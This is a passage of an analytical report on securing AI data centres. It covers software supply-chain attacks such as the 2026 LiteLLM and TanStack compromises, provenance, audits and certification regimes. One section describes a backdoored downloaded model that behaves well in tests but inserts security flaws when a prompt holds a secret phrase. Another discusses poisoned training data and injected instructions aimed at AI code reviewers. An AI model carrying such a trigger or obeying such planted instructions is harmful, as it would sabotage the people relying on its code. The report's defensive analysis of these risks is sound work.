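A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component's supplier, name, version and identifier, and the other components it depends on. It also records who compiled it and when. Most SBOMs use one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

Like a hardware bill of materials, an SBOM lets staff search for affected products after somebody discovers a problem, but it does not show that the components are safe. The search is especially useful for software, since a company may run packages it never chose but that its other packages depend on.

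### Signatures and build provenance

As with firmware, a valid signature does not show that software is harmless. The signer may be someone who stole the key, or a developer who did not know the file contained malware.

Build provenance is a record of which system built a package, from which source and with which instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades it in three levels above zero:

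- *Level 1* requires the record to exist, but anyone could forge it.
- *Level 2* requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, which exposes later changes to the package.
- *Level 3* also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the developer's build steps.

Provenance records let a customer reject a package built on an unknown computer. But a package with an accurate record can still be harmful if an attacker has changed the source code or the materials used in the build.

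### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs call AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python packages. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, blame a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system downloaded the scanner without specifying which version to use, and all build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the permanent credentials for publishing packages.

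The attackers apparently bypassed the build system and uploaded their packages directly, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and server access keys. Investigators found no malicious code in the project's source repository.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all installations took the latest version.

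A lock file made before the attack would have kept the malware out. LiteLLM's official container image, which fixes the versions of its dependencies, was unaffected. A three-day waiting period for new packages would also have blocked the malware. Reviewing the source code would have found nothing, and a vulnerability scan would not have detected the malware because it was new.

Provenance would have helped only if LiteLLM had already published it and customers had refused packages without it. The company later adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts packages from a named build process that holds a short-lived token, so there is no permanent credential to steal.

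In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. They then used the stolen tokens to push and approve malicious packages, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Version 1.107.0 ran a credential stealer every time Python started and could fetch more code, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026). An approval step adds very little protection if intruders can approve their own releases. The customer's lock file and waiting period do not depend on the supplier's accounts, so they are still worth having after the supplier improves its security.

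### TanStack and OpenAI, May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. OSV's advisory on the attack, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), explains that the attackers proposed a change from their own copy of the project, and TanStack's automated checks ran it with too many privileges. This let the attackers plant files in a cache that the genuine release process later used. Their code then read a short-lived publishing token from that process's memory.

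The packages therefore came from TanStack's real publishing identity. *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, an analysis by the security company CybelAngel, says they carried valid SLSA provenance and calls this the first documented case of malicious packages doing so on npm, the main JavaScript package store. SLSA Level 3 is supposed to prevent this kind of attack by requiring that no build can put false entries in another's cache. A customer who required Level 3 would still have relied on someone having tested that isolation.

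An SBOM could also have missed the malware. Each package fetched an extra component, ran it and then made the component's installation fail, after which the installer deleted it. A list compiled from the installed files would have omitted the component. Comparing the declared dependencies with those of the previous version would have revealed the addition and the fact that npm had no package of that name.

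OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attack affected two employees' devices and the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates that identify OpenAI's applications as genuine. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or misused the credentials, but it replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI applications by 12 June.

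After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun to impose a minimum age on new packages. It says this setting would have blocked the download, but the two devices had not yet received it. An auditor could easily have missed this by reading only the company's policy, but might have found it by testing a sample of devices.

| Check by the customer | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the public source code | Would have missed it | Would have missed it |
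| Valid provenance | Would have caught it only if LiteLLM had already published provenance | Would have missed it |
| Scan for known vulnerabilities | Would have missed it at first | Would have missed it at first |
| Lock file with earlier hashes | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Three-day wait | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Staging without real credentials | Would have limited the theft | Would have limited the theft |

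Waiting would have worked well in these cases because others discovered the malware quickly. The first user reported LiteLLM to PyPI after 79 minutes, and the TanStack advisory appeared in under five hours. NIST's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), the entry that a vulnerability scanner might use, followed about an hour after the advisory. If every customer waited three days, discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages. Waiting would also do little against a state that attacks one laboratory with code designed to stay inactive everywhere else.

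The wait also delays urgent security fixes, since these arrive as new packages. PyPI therefore recommends combining it with vulnerability scanning, so that staff can let such fixes through early.

These attacks reached developers' computers and build systems, but there is no public evidence that they reached a training cluster. Still, credentials stolen from a developer may give access to the cluster, so a certificate that doesn't cover developers' computers misses an obvious route to the weights. Attackers also target AI coding tools directly. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a fake extension for Anthropic's coding agent in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. The extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it from outside.

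### Downloaded models

A laboratory can apply much of the same procedure to an outside model. Staff compare the file's hash with the publisher's, verify any signature, and record who trained the model, on what data and from which earlier model.

Files in some older model formats can run code as soon as somebody opens them. The safetensors format avoids this danger because it stores only the model's numbers and a description of them. A model may still come with separate program files, which need the same checks as any other software.

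A model's provenance is harder to verify than a program's. An independent party can often rebuild a software package from its source and compare the results, but repeating a large training run would be extremely expensive and might not produce identical weights. A reviewer also can't read the weights like source code. A model could behave well in every test and then insert a security flaw into the code it writes whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase.

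Isolation is therefore the more dependable safeguard. The laboratory can first run the model without internet access, credentials or permission to change other systems, then give it only the access its task requires, which is very little for a model that only labels images. Models that write code for the cluster are much riskier, and staff should review their code as they would an outside contractor's.

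### Outside training data

For each dataset, a provenance record should give the source, the collection date, any later changes and a hash of every file. Hashes are especially important for datasets made up of web addresses, because the owner of a page can change it after the publisher has checked it. A hash won't reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher collected the page, because the poisoned page will match.

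The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires all outside data to enter a staging area physically separate from internal systems. The rule covers text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files. Automated screening checks for poisoned data and for instructions meant to manipulate a model, including any aimed at AI systems that review code. Data that fails screening stays in quarantine.

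Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection of such content "remains an open research problem" and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require laboratories to invest in research and ask whether adequate detection is achievable. A site could therefore meet the requirement and still train on poisoned data. A certifier can confirm that the operator screened its data but should not describe the data as clean.

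The draft is also unclear about human review. Under its overview, data stays in staging until it has passed both automated detection and human review, but the detailed control requires people to examine only quarantined data and lets the laboratory review just a sample of it. Under the narrower reading, nobody would look at the poisoned files that the detector missed.

The scale of training data explains why the drafters might allow this. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and the detector catches 99 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 990 poisoned documents and about a million harmless ones. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take more than eight years of full-time work, and ten poisoned documents would still get through. A capable attacker would get more through by testing documents against similar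 detectors first.

### Legal duties of software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The reporting duty includes products already on the market.

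The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also need an SBOM that covers at least the product's direct dependencies. They do not have to publish it, so an operator who wants a copy should ask for it in the contract. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

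The Act leaves gaps for an AI site. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, although some important and critical categories face stricter procedures. Open-source projects outside commercial activity are largely exempt, even though commercial software depends on them. The Act also does not cover software that a laboratory writes only for its own cluster, because the laboratory does not place it on the market.

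US federal policy, by contrast, has become less prescriptive. From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain a signed declaration from software makers that they followed secure development practices. It withdrew this general requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now sets its own requirements according to risk and may still ask for the declaration or an SBOM, so suppliers have to check each contract.

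The declaration was weak evidence because the maker judged itself, and such a declaration would probably not have revealed LiteLLM's badly configured scanner. A buyer who wants an outside assessment can ask for certification under SCS 9001, TIA's supply-chain security standard, which covers secure development and component tracing. That certificate applies to the supplier's management system, so the buyer still has to check each release.

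## Auditing a site and keeping the certificate valid

The safeguards described so far leave door logs, firmware measurements, supplier files and approval records. An auditor has to find out whether these records are true and whether they are enough. Since no draft standard for AI data centres has an independent certification scheme yet, the procedure has to come from other fields. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes for RAND and outlined similar ones for AI developers. Combined with ordinary audit practice, their steps give this sequence:

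1. *Self-assessment.* The operator compares the site with the standard and fixes what it can.
2. *Security plan.* The operator sets out the scope, the expected attacker and how the site meets each control.
3. *Choice of assessor.* The operator hires an accredited firm that did not help write the plan.
4. *Document review.* The assessor checks the plan against diagrams, settings and earlier reports.
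5. *Interviews.* Staff describe what they do in practice, including on night shifts.
6. *Inspection.* The assessor visits the site and chooses which racks, doors and records to examine.
7. *Attack testing.* Specialists try to break in under agreed rules.
8. *Findings.* The assessor grades each failure, and the operator may correct factual errors.
9. *Correction plan.* The operator sets a deadline and names a responsible person for each repair.
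10. *Decision.* A certifier who did not carry out the audit grants, limits or refuses the certificate.
11. *Monitoring.* The operator reports incidents and changes, and automated checks continue.
12. *Renewal.* The assessor repeats the full audit before the certificate expires.

Self-assessment helps a site prepare for an audit but is weak evidence of compliance. Mitch and colleagues describe a 2019 audit of US defence contractors, which had been allowed to declare their own compliance. The audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

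The third step is stricter than common practice. In many of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, auditors also advise companies on how to meet the rules. This helps small firms, but an auditor who recommended a safeguard will be reluctant to fail it. An operator that needs advice can get it from a different company.

### From a requirement to proof

Suppose the standard requires that only named administrators can reach the servers' management controllers. The security plan lists twelve people and describes a separate network with one controlled entry point. The assessor finds that the network diagram matches the firewall's rules, but this doesn't yet show that only those twelve people can reach the controllers.

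A night technician mentions that when a server hangs, she plugs a laptop into a spare port because the official route takes too long. The assessor picks 20 racks at random, follows the management cables and finds one that runs to the landlord's switch. Testers try to reach a controller from an office computer, a rented server and the landlord's switch, and succeed only from the switch.

Removing the cable would not be enough. One bad rack in a sample of 20 suggests about 20 in a hall of 400, but with such a small sample the true number could be from one to about a hundred. The operator therefore has to check every rack, give technicians a faster official route and scan daily for stray connections. The certifier should wait until the testers have failed from all three places and the controllers' login records show only the twelve approved names.

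Other kinds of control need different proof:

| Kind of control | Weak evidence | Convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff procedure, such as two approvals for a copy | A written policy | The system's complete record of copies, and a failed attempt with one approval |
| Machine setting | A screenshot from the operator | Settings read from machines the assessor chose |
| Physical barrier | A floor plan | An inspection and an attempt to get past it |
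| Detection of intruders | A contract with a monitoring firm | An unannounced test attack, with the time until somebody responded |

Even direct tests can mislead if the tools are poor. Companies that handle payment cards must meet an industry standard called PCI DSS, and assessors use scanning software to look for weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite research by Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) in which some of these scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses. An assessor can guard against this by putting a machine with known flaws on a test network and checking that the scanner finds them.

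### Why a yearly audit is too slow

If a safeguard fails on a random day, it will go unnoticed for six months on average if the site is audited only once a year. That delay may be tolerable for a missing staff policy, but it is far too long for the device that limits outgoing data in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. If a faulty update raised the limit from 1 megabit to 10 gigabits per second, an attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in just over 13 minutes instead of 93 days, so only an automatic alarm or cut-off could work in time.

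Changes at AI sites also create many chances for safeguards to fail. Staff replace broken servers, vendors issue new firmware, and a hall that ran small experiments in spring may hold the company's best model by autumn. An auditor's findings from spring, even if accurate at the time, could then describe different machines doing less sensitive work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as management and general security, once or twice a year. Events such as a new training run or an incident would trigger separate reviews, and software would continuously monitor settings that change quickly. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate when one of those conditions changed.

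Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed which changes in AI systems should trigger a new assessment. For a data centre, a reasonable test is whether the change could make a statement in the certificate false. This usually means that it affects who can reach the protected assets, which hardware or software the safeguards depend on, or which attackers the site should expect. A scheme could start with these rules:

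| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Identical replacement server that is in the inventory and passes attestation | Record it |
| New firmware for accelerators or management controllers | Run automated checks at once; assessor reviews a sample within a month |
| New hall, accelerator generation or type of storage | Assess before protected models use it |
| New outside connection, including remote access for a contractor | Assess before it opens |
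| New owner, landlord or security contractor | Review scope and access within a month |
| Model valuable enough to attract a stronger attacker | Assess against the higher level before it arrives |
| New published attack on hardware the certificate relies on | Flag the certificate; review the affected safeguards |
| Intrusion, or an unexplained attestation failure | Suspend the affected part until the assessor has investigated |

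The one-month deadlines are illustrative. The firmware rule puts the assessor's review after the update so that urgent fixes do not have to wait.

### Checking a site from outside

In a May talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed a way to make such monitoring credible to outsiders. Aarne, who works on compute policy at IAPS, wants operators to be able to prove how a data centre is configured and what it is running. Attestation and confidential computing already make this possible for individual devices, in what Aarne calls a patchwork. Aarne proposes extending them to the whole site and combining them with access controls that outsiders can verify and cameras that reveal tampering.

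Firmware measurements, door logs and camera footage would be more useful together than separately. Suppose a server restarts at 02:10 with a changed firmware measurement. The door log shows that one technician entered at 01:55, but the camera shows two people. None of these records proves an attack by itself, but an outside assessor who has all three can investigate a specific event the same morning.

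Most of this does not exist yet. Aarne says that researchers still have to develop some of the protocols and physical security technology. Much of the rest exists, but governments cannot require it until it has precise standards. The system would also miss any machine that nobody had connected to it, so an assessor would still need to visit, count the machines and compare the total with the inventory, and perhaps with the site's power use.

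The obvious objection is confidentiality. A stolen feed would help an intruder, because camera footage shows when guards change shifts and attestation reports can show which servers run old firmware. To address this, Aarne proposes proving claims without revealing the data behind them. For example, an operator might prove a model's general architecture without disclosing its weights.

This answer is fairly convincing for machines, where software can check the reports on site and send out only a result. It is harder to apply to cameras, because somebody has to look at the pictures. The operator could keep the footage, send the assessor a hash of each hour's recording and show selected hours on request. The assessor could then detect later changes to the footage, but not a false picture fed to the camera. The SL5 draft also bans cameras in Red Zones, which may limit them to the approaches.

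### How much an auditor can be sure of

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies' models, hardware and management. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the strength of the security, so an auditor could be highly confident that a site is badly protected.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor may miss | Estimated cost |
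|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system and mostly the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Direct evidence from samples, logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Compromised hardware suppliers; elaborate collusion | Several million dollars a year |
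| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and destructive tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-year. They thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

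A certificate for an SL5 site would need a level above AAL-2. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, but an SL5 site has to expect a capable state to recruit employees who would deceive the auditor. AAL-2 is a more realistic match for SL3, although a corrupt insider could still hide evidence from the auditor.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside their companies, which provides the best recent evidence of how much access assessors can get. These assessors' remit covers more than data centre security, including how models behave during training and use, so their reports cannot replace a site audit. But a site auditor would have to negotiate many of the same terms.

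Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions but can require redactions.

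In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers know about the removals only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them, and a site auditor should insist on the same right.

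In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

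Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

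Such interview rules would seriously weaken a site audit. The technician with the laptop would probably not be on an approved list, and the operator would have little reason to confirm her story. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A certifier could apply this by failing any control that the assessor could not test.

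Companies have good reason to worry about the information assessors take away. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An assessor that visits several laboratories would be an attractive target, so it should also meet strict security requirements. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored devices or work on the company's premises, and that different auditors see different parts of the operation. These measures reduce the danger without hiding evidence from the audit as a whole.

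### Competence, payment and liability

Site audits have an advantage over audits of AI models because experienced security testers already exist. Few are likely to know accelerator networks or liquid cooling well, so a lead auditor may need to hire specialists and take responsibility for their work. Many AI experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own.

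Payment is a harder problem to solve, because an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still hope to be hired again. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and said it would fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Auditing rules in other fields often limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, with thresholds of 10 or 15 per cent. Accenture is so large that it would probably pass that test, but the test does not measure how much it depends on Anthropic's products.

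Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes the financial motive but leaves OpenAI in control of access. Gyges (2026) similarly argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR, and points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. His conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check goes too far, since METR has already published information that Anthropic would not otherwise have had to explain. But he is right that access at the company's discretion is fragile. For site certification, it would be better for operators to pay into a common fund and for the certification scheme to assign the auditors.

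Liability can deter good auditors as well as careless ones. A small firm could face a claim many times its fee if a site it certified lost a valuable model, or be sued by an operator whose share price fell after an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore refuse the riskiest clients. They favour legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that either the company or the auditor remains liable for harm. This protection should not cover an auditor who reported that a control worked without testing it.

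### Reading a certificate

A customer might receive this certificate in December 2026:

> Site X meets Standard Z. Scope: facility and corporate systems. Controls tested March 2025. Two exceptions apply. Valid until December 2028.

It contains several warning signs:

- *Narrow scope.* "Facility and corporate systems" may leave out the accelerators, checkpoint storage and management network.
- *Unexplained exceptions.* One of the two could be a broken camera or an open route to the management controllers.
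- *Old test dates.* The tests took place 21 months ago, and the site may have replaced much of its hardware since.
- *No attack testing.* "Controls tested" could mean that somebody read the policies.
- *No named assessor.* The customer cannot check the assessor's accreditation, independence or experience.
- *No conditions.* The certificate remains valid until 2028 even if the operator adds a hall or suffers a break-in.

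The customer should ask for the auditor's report, or at least a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. A certificate can fit the most important of these into a few lines:

> Site X, Halls 1 to 3, including the management network and checkpoint storage, meets Standard Z against attackers up to SL3. Assessor A tested the site at AAL-2 in October 2026, including attacks on the network and building. The one exception is that visitor logs for Hall 2 are incomplete, and the correction is due by 31 January 2027. The certificate expires in October 2027, or earlier if the operator makes a listed change without review.

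## What comparable certification regimes have achieved

Certification of AI sites has no track record yet, so the case for it depends on how certificates have worked in other industries. The best evidence would be that certified organisations suffer fewer successful attacks than they would have without the certificate. This is hard to show because serious attacks are rare and victims often keep quiet about them. It is easier to test whether certified organisations have better safeguards, but better safeguards prevent attacks only if they close gaps that attackers would have used. Many regimes report only how many certificates they have issued, which measures demand for certification.

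### Why certified firms can look safer

Suppose careful firms have a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident each year and careless firms a 6 per cent chance. Careful firms find it easier to get a certificate, so 80 per cent of certified firms are careful, compared with 20 per cent of uncertified ones. The certificate itself changes nothing. The yearly incident rates are then:

> certified firms: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%
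>
> uncertified firms: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%

Certified firms have 46 per cent fewer incidents, and a government could honestly publish that figure about a worthless certificate.

With the same 80/20 split, this selection effect cannot produce a gap of more than 75 per cent, however reckless the careless firms are, because the certified group still contains a quarter as many careless firms as the uncertified one. If the gap is bigger, either the split between careful and careless firms is sharper than 80/20, the groups differ in some other way, or certification itself does some good.

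Evaluators can reduce the problem by following the same firms before and after certification, or by comparing firms that a rule forced to certify with similar firms just outside the rule. Offering free certification to randomly chosen firms would be better still, but none of the evaluations below did this.

### RAND's comparison of American regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared American regimes that make private companies protect dangerous facilities or sensitive data. They chose regimes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether companies could opt out. The text refers to seven regimes, but the table that introduces them lists eight. A later table has seven because it omits FedRAMP.

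| Regime | Run by | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (CFATS) | CISA | Cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without revision; legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP) | Industry body and federal regulator | Some companies did not fully follow the early voluntary rules |
| Nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Inspections focus on plants with repeated or serious events; the regulator can revoke licences |
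| Contractors with classified information (NISP) | Pentagon agency | Detailed rules are clear but can deter small firms |
| Contractors with sensitive defence information (DFARS) | Pentagon | Audits found gaps despite contractors' declarations |
| Cloud services (FedRAMP) | General Services Administration (GSA) | Approvals fell behind demand; some agencies used unapproved services |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Health department | The number of investigators fell while breaches rose |
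| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | Industry council | Some scanners missed known flaws |

The team also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. These interviews are limited evidence for the comparison because they mainly concerned which safeguards AI laboratories find difficult and how the government could help. Few of the interviewees worked at an AI laboratory at the time.

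Mitch and colleagues conclude that a working regime needs four elements: a body with the legal power, staff and expertise to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. The health regime had too few staff. It covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000. The department at first relied mostly on self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

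The electricity grid is the best example of why rules need consequences for breaking them. The industry body had no power to punish companies that neglected its voluntary rules, so it asked Congress for help, and a 2005 law made the rules enforceable. Even regimes with strong powers seem to use them sparingly. They usually give a company a deadline to fix its faults and save penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

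Requirements can prescribe exact safeguards or set goals and let each site choose how to meet them. Exact rules suit the payment card industry, where companies handle similar data on similar systems. Goals suit chemical sites better because the sites vary more. A fence makes sense around a factory but not around a university campus where one building contains dangerous chemicals. AI sites use similar computing equipment, since it comes from a few vendors, but their buildings vary. A standard could therefore prescribe exact settings for management controllers and set goals for the perimeter.

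The four elements are sensible, but the study offers limited proof that they improve security. Every case is an existing regime, so there is no unregulated industry for comparison. The study mostly measures success by whether companies complied. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that public data on the companies' security was too limited to show which approach works best.

### FedRAMP's costs and its approval of GCC High

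FedRAMP is probably the closest of these regimes to a certificate for an AI data centre. It covers large computing services, uses accredited outside assessors and takes its controls from NIST's catalogue. The US government created it in 2011 so that one security review of a cloud service could serve every agency.

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) asked six agencies and 13 cloud providers what a FedRAMP approval cost. Eight providers gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Most of the agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service fell between $69,000 and $400,000. Few had tracked their actual spending, and the estimates covered different things. One provider's figure of about $367,000 included only the assessor's fee, while a small company's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its systems. The lower figures probably understate the full cost. The White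 House budget office wanted FedRAMP to reduce costs but had not told agencies which costs to record, so it could not tell whether the program was doing so.

Agencies had to use FedRAMP, but in early fiscal 2023 nine of them, including GSA, which runs the programme, reported using cloud services without FedRAMP approval. Mitch and colleagues attribute such workarounds to delays, citing GAO's report. Faster approvals alone might not have solved the problem, because the reasons agencies gave GAO include special needs and services that predated FedRAMP, and GAO also blames weak monitoring by the budget office.

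There is little evidence about whether FedRAMP made agencies more secure. In 2019 almost half of 24 agencies told GAO that the programme had improved the security of their data, but this was their opinion, and GAO did not measure breaches. Agencies also have to do part of the security work themselves when they use an approved service. In June 2026 GAO made 12 recommendations to three agencies that had not fully implemented key cloud security practices.

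The most troubling evidence comes from FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The investigative newsroom ProPublica described the review in March 2026. The Justice Department had already approved the product when the review began in April 2020. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers, and suggested starting with email alone. After 480 hours of work and 18 detailed technical sessions, they still didn't have the diagrams. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval.

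Agencies could use GCC High while the review continued, so it spread through the government and the defence industry. The Justice Department pressed for approval. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024, but the new team managed to examine only two of GCC High's many services. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. According to an internal summary, refusal would have affected agencies that already used the product.

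Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The second point is a fair criticism of the requirements, but it is not a reason to approve a system that a reviewer could not assess.

The assessors' position was also weak. According to a former reviewer, two firms paid by Microsoft told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because assessors might be unwilling to criticise a client in an official report. An agency that read only the official assessment would not have seen the warnings.

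An honest assessor can also be deceived. US prosecutors have charged a former Accenture employee with hiding a cloud platform's defects from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

### Faster approvals since 2025

FedRAMP approvals have become much faster. They took more than a year on average when the government ordered a reform in 2024, according to GSA (2025). By August 2025, GSA estimated that they took about five weeks, as Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports. FedRAMP reports 144 approvals in fiscal 2025 and says it eliminated the backlog.

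These figures measure output, and they would look the same whether reviewers had become more efficient or had asked fewer questions. The ProPublica investigation found that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees left and a budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Under that definition, a buyer would be wrong to treat approval as proof of security.

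The new process, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written description with measurable security indicators, which should make a certificate easier to check and update. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes pilot submissions that ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". It also notes that no participant wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as a SOC 2 report. This suggests that AI overlays may not save much work by reusing old audits.

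The AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full FedRAMP 20x process at Class C, roughly the old moderate level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Nearly 100 products had begun the process by November. No product had a 20x certificate at Class D, the successor to the high level, so there is no evidence yet on how well the faster process handles the most sensitive systems.

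### Defence contractors and CMMC

Mitch and colleagues explain that a 2019 audit found defence contractors' self-declarations unreliable, which led to a stricter version of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under this version, many contractors need an independent assessment to win contracts.

CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves against basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements for protecting sensitive information, and accredited outside firms assess most contractors that handle the more important kinds. Level 3 adds safeguards against capable states, and the Pentagon's own assessors check compliance. Dividing assessments between private firms and government in this way is a useful precedent for AI, because private firms know less than governments about how foreign intelligence services operate.

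The 2019 audit does not show that certificates prevent theft. It is too early to judge the results of certification, because the contracting rule took effect in November 2025 and the Pentagon planned to phase in outside certification more widely from November 2026. Repeating the audit on certified contractors would at least show whether they now have the protections that were missing.

Cost is a larger problem for defence contractors than for AI laboratories. Small contractors often have no security staff, and many firms with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that the rules were a serious barrier to defence work. If such firms leave, the remaining contractors may be more secure on average even if no firm has improved. Here too, the selection effect could make CMMC look more effective than it is in any later comparison.

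### Cyber Essentials and its insurance figures

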